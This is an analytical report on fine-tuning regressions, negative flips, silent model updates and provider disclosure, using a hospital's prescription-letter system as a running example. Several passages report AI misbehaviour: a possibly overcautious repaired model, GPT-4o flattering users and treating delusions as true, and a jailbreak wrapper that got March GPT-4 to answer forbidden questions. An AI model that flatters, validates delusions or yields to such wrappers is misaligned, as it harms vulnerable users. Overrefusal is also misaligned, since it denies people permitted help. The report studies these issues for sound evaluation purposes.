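Constrained training removes the part of each fine-tuning update that would weaken refusals. If an update would change two quantities by 0.3 and −0.2, and the second change would weaken refusals, the method applies only the first. A company that receives an already fine-tuned model would have to repeat the fine-tuning to apply the method. Several methods of this type barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning when Seth and colleagues tested them.

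A patch changes the parameters after training. In its simplest form it is

repaired model = fine-tuned model + *α* × (safety-trained reference − original model)

and takes seconds to apply. The strength *α* needs care. For the medical model, a simple patch with *α* = 0.2 raised HarmBench refusals to 72.0%, but a full-strength patch in another run cut them to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%.

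Some repaired models refused more often than the originals. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's average refusal rate was 80.3% before legal training and 93.6% after constrained training. This may be an improvement, but the average does not include refusals of harmless requests, so the model could also have become overcautious. The comparisons also come from single runs of the company's own tool.

Stopping early works because models often learn the task before the misalignment appears. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 in one run, and its alignment declined only afterwards. But Schreiber and Goldstein called a checkpoint safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, and a real shift can be too small for the test to detect. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared so early that stopping before it meant keeping less than 90% of the task performance.

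Internal readings can show a shift that does not appear in a model's reasoning, but they do not show whether the shift is harmful. For example, training on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and training on harmful answers added a further shift only about half as large. Kaplan therefore recommends comparing the reading with that of a model trained on harmless data of the same kind. Two training runs on identical data also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits.

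Retesting needs the least access, and developers need it to check that any other remedy has worked. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which publishers would state whether they repeated the safety tests after each change and compared the results with the base model's. To retest, the hospital would run the same questions on the original and fine-tuned models, with reasoning on and off, and add questions about its own risks, such as requests for controlled drugs. It would have to repeat the tests after every further round of fine-tuning. If the provider updates the model without changing its name, the hospital may not know when to repeat them.

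## Experiments on regressions when one model replaces another

Instead of fine-tuning the model it has, the hospital may switch to a newer one, usually because that one scores better on average. A better average can hide new failures. Suppose the hospital tests both models on 1,000 letters with known answers:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
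| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92% on 1,000 cases because the new model fixes 50 old errors and makes 30 new ones. The negative flip rate is the number of new errors divided by the total number of cases, here 3%. The two accuracy figures show only the net gain of 20 correct cases, which would be the same if the new model had fixed 20 errors and made none, or fixed 100 and made 80.

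### Why new errors cost more than familiar ones

People and programs adapt to the errors a model usually makes. If the old model often misreads doses in children's letters, the pharmacists learn to check those letters, and a programmer may write a rule that sends them for review. If the new model reads children's letters well but makes mistakes with kidney patients, the pharmacists gain little from the fixes at first because they still check the children's letters, and nobody is looking for the new errors.

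Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, ran an experiment using a computer game in which workers hired online decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the game compute the right answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted its advice would break even on average. Its errors followed a rule, such as being wrong on all blue squares, that workers could learn from experience.

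Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for some workers. When the new version made no new errors, the teams earned more. When it failed on objects the old one had got right, they earned less than teams that kept the old Marvin.

An update can reduce the earnings of a worker who knows the old rule. With the old version, that worker accepts Marvin's advice on 80 of every 100 objects and earns $3.20. Suppose the new version is wrong on 15 objects, 10 of which the old version got right. If the worker carries on as before, 70 correct answers earn $2.80 and 10 wrong ones cost $1.60, which leaves $1.20. The game probably exaggerates the harm to experts, because its designers assigned the right answers at random and players could not judge an object for themselves. A pharmacist may recognise an implausible dose whichever model wrote it.

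Bansal and colleagues also measured the share of an old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. For the hospital's letters, this compatibility score is 870 ÷ 900, or 96.7%. When they trained classifiers on 200 records and then on 5,000, the scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score is puzzling because, if the old model was right on 70% of cases, the new one could be right on at most 58%, despite having more training data. Readers cannot check this because the paper reports how well the models ranked cases, not their accuracy.

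### Flips without any improvement

Negative flips occur even when developers train the same model twice. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many.

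Xie, Lai and colleagues found the same in language models (*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, 2021). They fine-tuned BERT twice on each of seven tasks, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On average, 4.3% of cases became wrong. The paper's text gives a maximum of 3.56%, but its fullest table shows up to 11.4%, on a task with only about 300 test examples. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports a rate of at least 1.55% on other language tasks.

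When Xie and colleagues moved from BERT to a larger version, accuracy at recognising duplicate questions rose by 0.35 points, but 2.8% of cases went from right to wrong. Retraining the smaller model had the same effect on 2.3% of cases, so most of these flips may have had little to do with size. A developer who trains a new model should therefore compare its negative flip rate, the share of cases that go from right to wrong, with that of a retrained copy of the old one.

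New errors can still cluster in one type of input. Xie and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences that differed only by a synonym and asked whether the two sentences meant the same thing. In one run, the old model got every pair right, and the larger model got 42% of them wrong.

### Training a model to keep old answers

A training objective is the quantity that training tries to make small, normally the error on the training data. Developers can add a penalty for losing answers that the old model had right. Yan and colleagues minimise

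error on the task + *w* × (distance between the new and old models' outputs)

where *w* is 6 for examples that the old model got right and 1 for the rest. The new model thus learns to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was correct. The objective is a form of distillation, with the old model as the teacher.

The table shows the effect of this on three replacements. I calculated the numbers of fixed and broken images from the paper's error rates.

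| Replacement | Training | New model's accuracy | Fixed per 1,000 | Broken per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | Ordinary | 69.7% | 64 | 64 |
| | With penalty | 69.5% | 21 | 24 |
| Larger model | Ordinary | 74.2% | 93 | 49 |
| | With penalty | 73.5% | 66 | 29 |
| Larger model and twice the data | Ordinary | 76.2% | 151 | 36 |
| | With penalty | 72.1% | 102 | 24 |

Yan and colleagues describe the increase in error as slight, which is fair for the first two replacements. In the third, the penalty prevented about 12 new errors per 1,000 images but also prevented about 49 fixes. That is worthwhile only if a new error does more than four times as much harm as a fix does good. For the larger model without extra data, that threshold is only about 1.3 times. The penalty seems to increase error most when the old model is much worse than the new one, because the new model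 is then learning from a poor one.

Two teams disagree about the best penalty. Bansal and colleagues gave extra weight to errors on examples that the old model got right, which worked better than imitating the old model's outputs. Yan and colleagues tried the same rule as a "naive" baseline and found that it barely reduced flips. The results may differ because the old models in the Bansal study had been trained on only 200 examples, so their outputs were not worth imitating.

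A penalty does not always lower accuracy. Xie and colleagues applied theirs only to examples that the old model got right and the new model was currently getting wrong. With the larger BERT, the average negative flip rate fell from 4.6% to 2.9% and accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.3%. But they trained the penalized models for six to eight passes through the data and the ordinary ones for four to six, so the longer training may account for some of the gain.

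Another remedy works without the old model. Xie and colleagues trained five models with different seeds and took a majority vote, which cut flips from 4.3% to 1.9% when the design stayed the same. Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one. An alternative that runs only one model is to train 20 and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on examples the others get right. On one task this lowered flips from 4.3% to 2.8%, though the test covered only about 200 sentence pairs.

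### Compatible updates for large language models

An adapter fits only the base model it was trained on, so a developer who moves to a new base model has to train a new adapter. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, trained adapters for successive versions of the Phi, Llama and Vicuna models, using the same task data and training procedure. They found that newer versions got some multiple-choice questions wrong that older versions had answered correctly (negative flips). They also found regressions in mathematics and summaries.

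Their remedy starts from the new adapter and trains it further on the same data. At each token, training keeps the adapter close to the ordinary new model if its prediction is correct and pulls it towards the old model if not. For example, if a training letter contains "5 mg twice daily" and the adapter predicts "once" where the old model predicted "twice", training pulls the adapter towards "twice".

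The rule applies whether or not the old model was right, so the new model can also learn the old model's mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues see some value in that, because users may have learned to cope with a familiar wrong answer. They therefore propose counting a change from one wrong answer to another as an inconsistency. The negative flip rate ignores such changes.

The method reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. These were seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, and larger models may behave differently. The hospital could use the method only if it had the parameters of both base models. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes a way to avoid extra training by blending the old and new models' parameters, which presumably requires both models to have the same design.

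Models that answer questions about images need to learn to decline unanswerable ones, but they may also start declining questions they used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) keeps the answering model and adds a veto, with a threshold chosen on separate images to limit the loss of correct answers. The veto can turn an answer into a refusal but never into a different answer.

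### The same prompt on successive models

Customers who use a model through a provider usually cannot retrain it this way, but they can rewrite their prompts. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested four prompts on five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023. The models labeled 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions among programmers as toxic or non-toxic. The five models form 10 pairs of an older and a newer model, which gives 80 combinations of pair, prompt and dataset. In 59% of these combinations, the newer model was less accurate than the older one.

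The table gives the accuracy of three of the prompts on the online comments.

| Model | Bare instruction | Detailed definition of "toxic" | Instruction with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 86.2% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 (March 2023) | 76.7% | 91.5% | 73.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (September 2023) | 68.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% |

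The detailed prompt was the best on the first three models, but the prompt with examples beat it on the fourth. Between March and June 2023, the bare instruction lost 9.6 points and the prompt with examples gained 4.1. A developer who used the alias gpt-3.5-turbo would have got this change without choosing it. Developers therefore have reason to keep rejected prompts and retest them on each new model.

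Accuracy is a poor measure on these comments. Only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9%, more than any prompt in the table. Ma and colleagues report similar results with F1, a score that accounts for missed toxic comments. Results also varied greatly between models on the programmers' discussions, which were more evenly split.

Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Updates that raised overall accuracy still broke at least one correct prediction 88% of the time. Ma and colleagues tested whether these were borderline cases by asking each question 20 times with some randomness switched on. In 64% of the regressions, all 20 answers agreed. Developers therefore cannot find all the cases at risk by looking only for those where the model's answers vary. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving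 Training* (2025) similarly notes that image classifiers can lose correct answers they had given with high confidence.

### Output contracts

A program that uses a model's answers may depend on their form as well as their content. Many applications ask for JSON, a text format that programs can read. For the hospital, a correct reply might be:

```
{"drug": "amoxicillin", "dose_mg": 500}
```

If a new model adds "Here is the result:" before its output, a person will not mind, but the program that reads the reply may stop.

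Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that the customer write such requirements down as a contract, with a threshold for each kind of risk. In their example, a coding assistant's database code must pass more than 95% of tests, all its JSON must be valid, and none of its code may break the security rules. If a new model misses any threshold, a person reviews it before the customer adopts it. The contract resembles a precondition on the program that receives the model's output, but it also sets an allowed failure rate, which Jézéquel and Meyer's preconditions did not need.

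In April 2026 they published a trial with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable, but structured output varied:

- Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python.
- Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata.
- Haiku 3.5 added explanations when told to return only code.

In this small trial, the researchers entered the prompts by hand in Anthropic's web interface, ran each three to five times and did not report pass rates by category. The interface showed model names but not exact versions, and several comparisons were between small and large models rather than successive versions.

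They also suggest that a silent update may explain why a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, but chance could explain it too. A prompt that fails 20% of the time passes three runs in a row 51% of the time, so a day without failures followed by a day with at least one would happen about once in four tries, even if the model had not changed. The trial shows that such contracts can reveal differences that matter to a program, but not how often updates break them.

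### A test suite for a model that varies

Ordinary regression tests, in which there is one right result and a single failure means something broke, don't work for a model that may answer the same question differently each time. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends a fixed set of important cases and past failures for software such as clinical research platforms. Developers would run it whenever the model, prompt, search method or underlying documents change, and check whether the answers still meet set requirements, not whether the text is identical. Zhou offers no measurements, but the experiments above and some arithmetic suggest how to build such a suite.

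The hospital first needs a noise floor, the number of flips that appear when nothing has changed. It can measure this by running the old model twice, as Kaplan did. If the model answers a letter correctly with probability *p*, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is *p* × (1 − *p*). Suppose the model is always right on 900 of the 1,000 letters and right nine times in ten on the other 100. Rerunning it will then produce about 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 negative flips, so 30 flips after an update would be clear evidence of a change. If instead it is right only eight times in ten on 200 letters, the noise floor is 32, and 30 flips would not be evidence of a change.

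Repeated sampling lowers this floor. If the hospital runs each letter five times and takes the majority answer, the number of flips falls from 9 to about 1. But patients' letters go through the model only once, so if the chance of a right answer falls from 90% to 70%, errors triple, even though the majority of five is still right 84% of the time. The hospital should therefore record both the majority answer and how often each letter passes.

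Format checks need no expert to mark the answers, so they are cheap to run many times:

```
record = parse_json(reply)
require fields(record) == {"drug", "dose_mg"}
require record.dose_mg is a number
```

A reply can pass all three lines and still give the wrong dose, so the suite also needs letters with known answers. If the contract requires valid output every time, the suite must be large, because five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, by the arithmetic used earlier for safe records.

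Ma and colleagues argue that tests should pass or fail on slices, groups of similar cases, because single predictions change too often and the overall average hides too much. In their set of programmers' discussions, 42.5% were toxic, but these accounted for 90% of regressions. Suppose 40 of the hospital's 1,000 letters are about kidney patients, and 10 of the 30 new errors are among them. If the old model got 38 of these letters right and the new one corrects neither of the old model's two errors, accuracy on this group falls from 95% to 70% while overall accuracy rises to 92%. The hospital should choose its slices before it sees the results. With 20 slices and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it should expect one false alarm per update on average.

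The hospital also needs to know when the system starts treating a letter differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic for this:

drift = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

The outcomes are broad categories, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the old and new versions each send 100 of the 1,000 letters to a pharmacist, but 40 of the letters differ, then 40 letters have lost the pharmacist's check and another 40 have gained it, so drift is 8%. The hospital can then read the 40 letters that lost the check. It can also measure the noise floor for drift by comparing the old version with itself.

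The statistic cannot show whether a change is good or bad, and it misses a wrong dose if both versions answer. Abbas and colleagues therefore pair it with tests of correctness. They have not tried it on a working system. They also recommend adding new test cases at each update, drawn from inputs that have shifted since the last one. Otherwise, developers who keep adjusting a prompt until it passes on the same 1,000 letters may end up with one that works only on those letters.

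## Observed changes and withdrawals of models behind live applications

The hospital can run its test suite before it switches to a new model. But if the model runs on a provider's computers, the provider can replace it without asking the hospital, or stop offering it. Since 2023, outside researchers have recorded several such changes, and news outlets have reported a few withdrawals.

### What a model name fixes

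The hospital's program names a model in every request, using either a pinned version or an alias:

```
model = "example-2026-03-14"    # pinned version
model = "example-latest"        # alias
```

If the provider releases a new model in June, the first line keeps calling the March model until the provider retires it, while the second calls the new one.

A model's name does not always show whether the model behind it can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces `deepseek-chat`, a name offered by the Chinese company DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek announced these releases, so customers could follow them in its changelog. A customer who assumed that the name always referred to the same model would have tested only the first release and used the other nine untested.

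Pinning a model's name mainly fixes its parameters. Its answers also depend on the surrounding software, which can change separately or differ between companies that offer the same model.

| Layer | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Parameters, through further training or quantization | Together AI runs one open model in a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same model |
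| System | System prompt (the provider's standing instructions), safety filters, tools, reasoning budget, routing between models | Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not |
| Surface | Differences between the chatbot and the service for developers | OpenAI may send sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model |

Anthropic's serving faults in August 2025 showed that answers can get worse while the parameters stay the same.

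In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how much the interface can affect a model's behaviour. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a trusting user drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of mania. Two research assistants scored each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

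GPT-4o scored 12.7 per reply for harmful behaviour when tested through the developers' interface (the API) and 7.4 on the ChatGPT website. It suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website. OpenAI offers the API model names used in the test so that developers can evaluate the models in ChatGPT. Either the models or the software around them differed, and outsiders could not tell which. A safety result from the API may therefore not describe what people see on the website.

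### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two dated versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but the study started much of the debate about models changing over time. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
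| Code that runs exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing added text | 52% | 70% |
| Questions that need several searches of Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The June version wrote better code but put formatting marks around it, so a program that ran the reply directly would fail. On the Wikipedia questions, the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form the surrounding software could not read. The same update could therefore break one application and repair another. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. For example, its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

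On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. It follows that between 4.2% and 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and up to 4% went from wrong to right.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes the widespread conclusion that GPT-4 had lost ability. The first version of the study behind that conclusion tested the model on 500 numbers that were all prime, so the right answer was always "yes". Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In the transcripts, the model listed the possible factors but did not divide by them. On this account, both versions were guessing, and the update changed only which answer the model usually guessed.

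Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. A company builds a model's capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, and later fine-tuning can bring them out or suppress them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected fine-tuning to change behaviour greatly while leaving capabilities much the same.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and the table uses this version. The March score of 84% does not necessarily answer the objection, because a simple shortcut could produce it. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 67% of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite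 and every other number prime would get all the primes and about 67% of the composites right, or about 84% overall.

The match with GPT-4's score may be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues also read eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound. But checking the last digit is enough to solve most of the test, so the test is weak evidence that the March model could recognise primes, and the objection is still reasonable.

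The distinction between lost ability and changed behaviour matters less to someone whose application has stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that users find working prompts through trial and error, and a change in behaviour can make those prompts useless even if the ability remains. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had built on OpenAI's models, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that "the behavior changes without you knowing". Developers can sometimes recover the ability with little work. For example, they could remove the formatting marks from the code GPT-4 generated with a few lines of their own, once they knew the marks were there.

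*ChatLog* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's score on questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Results then stayed fairly stable until another change between June and July. This pattern suggests that behaviour changes in steps when a provider releases a new version.

### One name tested twice

SpiralBench, a project that tests chatbots on conversations about delusions, tested `gpt-5-chat-latest` in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model name again in early October with 14 of the same opening messages, and GPT-5 graded both sets of replies. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but helpful behaviour was well ahead by October.

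The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The research assistants, who graded only the October replies, scored them 5.05 for helpful and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of about 2.6 to one. The sample was also small, at fourteen conversations. However, GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a difference in the test set-up is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

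Kirgis and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the version had stayed the same. OpenAI documents the name as pointing to the GPT-5 version currently used in ChatGPT, so customers had been told that the model behind it could change, but not when, or how it would behave afterwards. Whether this was a silent update depends on whether OpenAI published a version and date for the change, and Kirgis and colleagues identify neither. With only two observations, they also cannot tell whether the model, its instructions or its filters changed.

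Customers can date a change in a model more precisely by asking it the same questions every night. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions, and 2.8% of answers differed between runs of the March version and 7.0% between runs of the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed. If a customer asked 100 such questions a night, about seven changed answers would be normal, and 27 would stand out the next morning.

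### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could learn of such changes from public information. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and assessed seven hosts that run other companies' models with four further questions.

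| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version that it tested for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders tie a response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
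| Says which exact version its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |

Providers do not always document a promise that a model with a dated name will stay fixed. The changelogs mostly covered new models and prices. Abraham and Bucknall write that four providers also describe changes in a version's behaviour, but their accompanying count is three.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for models it calls `gpt-5-main` and `gpt-5-thinking`. OpenAI's API offers dated versions such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report does not specify which of them, if any, produced the scores. A hospital could pin a version and still not know whether the published results apply to it.

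The score of zero for tying a response to an evaluation partly reflects a strict standard. Abraham and Bucknall test whether a response can be matched to an evaluation using public information. Anthropic comes close, because it reports that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7 and it uses fixed names in its API. It still scores zero because outsiders cannot verify that the parameters, instructions and filters behind a response are the ones Anthropic tested. For some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's report also gives the highest score across several internal versions.

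The weaker link, a report that names the pinned version, would help the hospital a good deal, even if the hospital had to trust the provider. Replicate, one of the hosts, comes closer to the strict standard because it identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, much like a commit hash on a model hub. Customers can keep calling an old deployment by its code, but they still rely on Replicate to run the one they asked for.

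One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody independently rescored the providers. The scores relied only on public documents and ordinary API access, so a provider that keeps careful records internally, or shares them with large customers under contract, would get no credit for them. The scorecard measures disclosure and cannot show how often silent updates happen.

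Contracts can also limit outside testing. Six of the nine providers either prohibit benchmarking or restrict the use of their models for competing products in wording that might also cover benchmarking. The second kind of clause probably poses little risk to a hospital that tests a model for its own use, but it may make a researcher hesitate to publish a comparison.

### Models that users lost and got back

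Kirgis and colleagues describe two reversals involving GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users so heavily that many found it unusable. OpenAI restored the earlier behaviour after a week. In August it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had emphasised GPT-5's better coding and lower rate of false statements, but many users missed the old model's manner and the rapport they felt they had built with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon announced that paying users would get GPT-4o back.

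The August complaint was about tone rather than wrong answers, so an accuracy test would not have predicted it. Developers of companion apps and writing tools would need examples of tone in their tests, because it is part of what their customers pay for. OpenAI could reverse both decisions quickly because it still had the earlier models and controlled the website, but its customers could not have restored either model themselves.

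A model's retirement date can also depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew a version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Amazon planned to keep it until August 2026. A second host can therefore give customers more time, but the hospital would have to test the model again there because filters and numerical precision can differ.

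### OpenAI and Cursor

Disputes between companies can also threaten a working application. In August 2026, SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

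OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Musk's companies had broken them before. It cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it described as the most the contract provided. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor could choose an earlier shutoff date. OpenAI would not supply any new models before the shutoff.

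The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) reports that Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Cursor already worked with other companies' models, so it could probably have survived the loss. An application built around one provider's model would have had 76 days to choose, test and install a replacement.

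The cutoff never took effect. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date, and that SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product and adds the GPT-6 family. The companies mentioned stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their output, but did not publish the details or the financial terms.

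Developers who moved away from OpenAI's models before November turned out to have done so unnecessarily. Those who waited took a risk, and for the last 20 days they had no date to plan around. Regression tests could not have detected the threat, because the model had not changed. Abraham and Bucknall recall a precedent from July 2025, when Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products.

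### Reasons to replace a model and the need for notice

Providers sometimes replace a model because the new one is safer. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, and Google changed the available Gemini versions twice during the work. The paper reports that attempts to persuade people to commit physical violence fell by about 50 percentage points between the earlier previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the version released in June 2025. GPT-4 improved in a similar way in 2023. When Chen and colleagues wrapped forbidden questions in a popular trick for evading safeguards, the March version answered 78% of them and the June version 31%, so customers who pinned the March version for stability also kept that weakness.

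Providers also withdraw old models because of cost. An old model occupies chips that could run a newer one, and as its customers leave, more of that capacity sits idle. Most providers could not keep every version running forever at a reasonable price.

Neither a dangerous fault nor the need to save money justifies changing a model without a record. A provider that discovers a dangerous fault may have to act before it can warn anyone, but it can still publish the date and nature of the change afterwards. Retirement to save money is seldom urgent, so the provider can give notice well in advance. Users also spend more of their time testing when providers retire versions sooner. A hospital that needs eight weeks to test each replacement spends about 15% of its time testing if versions last a year, and about 31% if they last six months.

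Providers' terms on replacement and retirement vary:

- Anthropic documents that its aliases "update over time".
- Google's automatically updated alias points to the latest stable Gemini model.
- Groq, a host, automatically sends requests for some retired Llama models to newer ones.
- Some providers give shorter notice for preview and experimental models than for generally available ones.

Groq's practice keeps an application running, but the customer may not notice that the model has changed. For the hospital, an error message would be safer than an untested model, provided that staff could process letters by hand until they had fixed the program. The newer model might be the better option for a shop's chatbot.

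In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changes in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways". He was sceptical that GPT-4 had got worse, but thought the lack of release notes might matter more than whether it had (Willison, 2023). The European Union's AI Act has since introduced requirements for documentation, transparency and monitoring after release, and a code of practice for general-purpose models covers the reporting of updates.

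According to Abraham and Bucknall, these rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining which changes count. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning. A new system prompt or safety filter can change a model's answers while requiring almost no computing power. The rules concern disclosure and fresh evaluation, which would not by themselves keep an old version available. In Cursor's case, a private contract set the length of notice.

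Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure. A large change in what a model can do, or in how often it refuses, would require a new safety evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require the provider to update its documentation. The provider would also record any change to a component such as the system prompt, filters or routing in a public log within a set time.

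The log seems the best place to start because providers know when they edit a component, so nobody has to agree on how much drift is too much. The other two triggers depend on thresholds, for which Abraham and Bucknall give only illustrations. They also acknowledge that providers could tune their models to a known set of test prompts. The hospital could use the log to decide when to run its tests, but it would still need the tests to find out whether its letters were affected.
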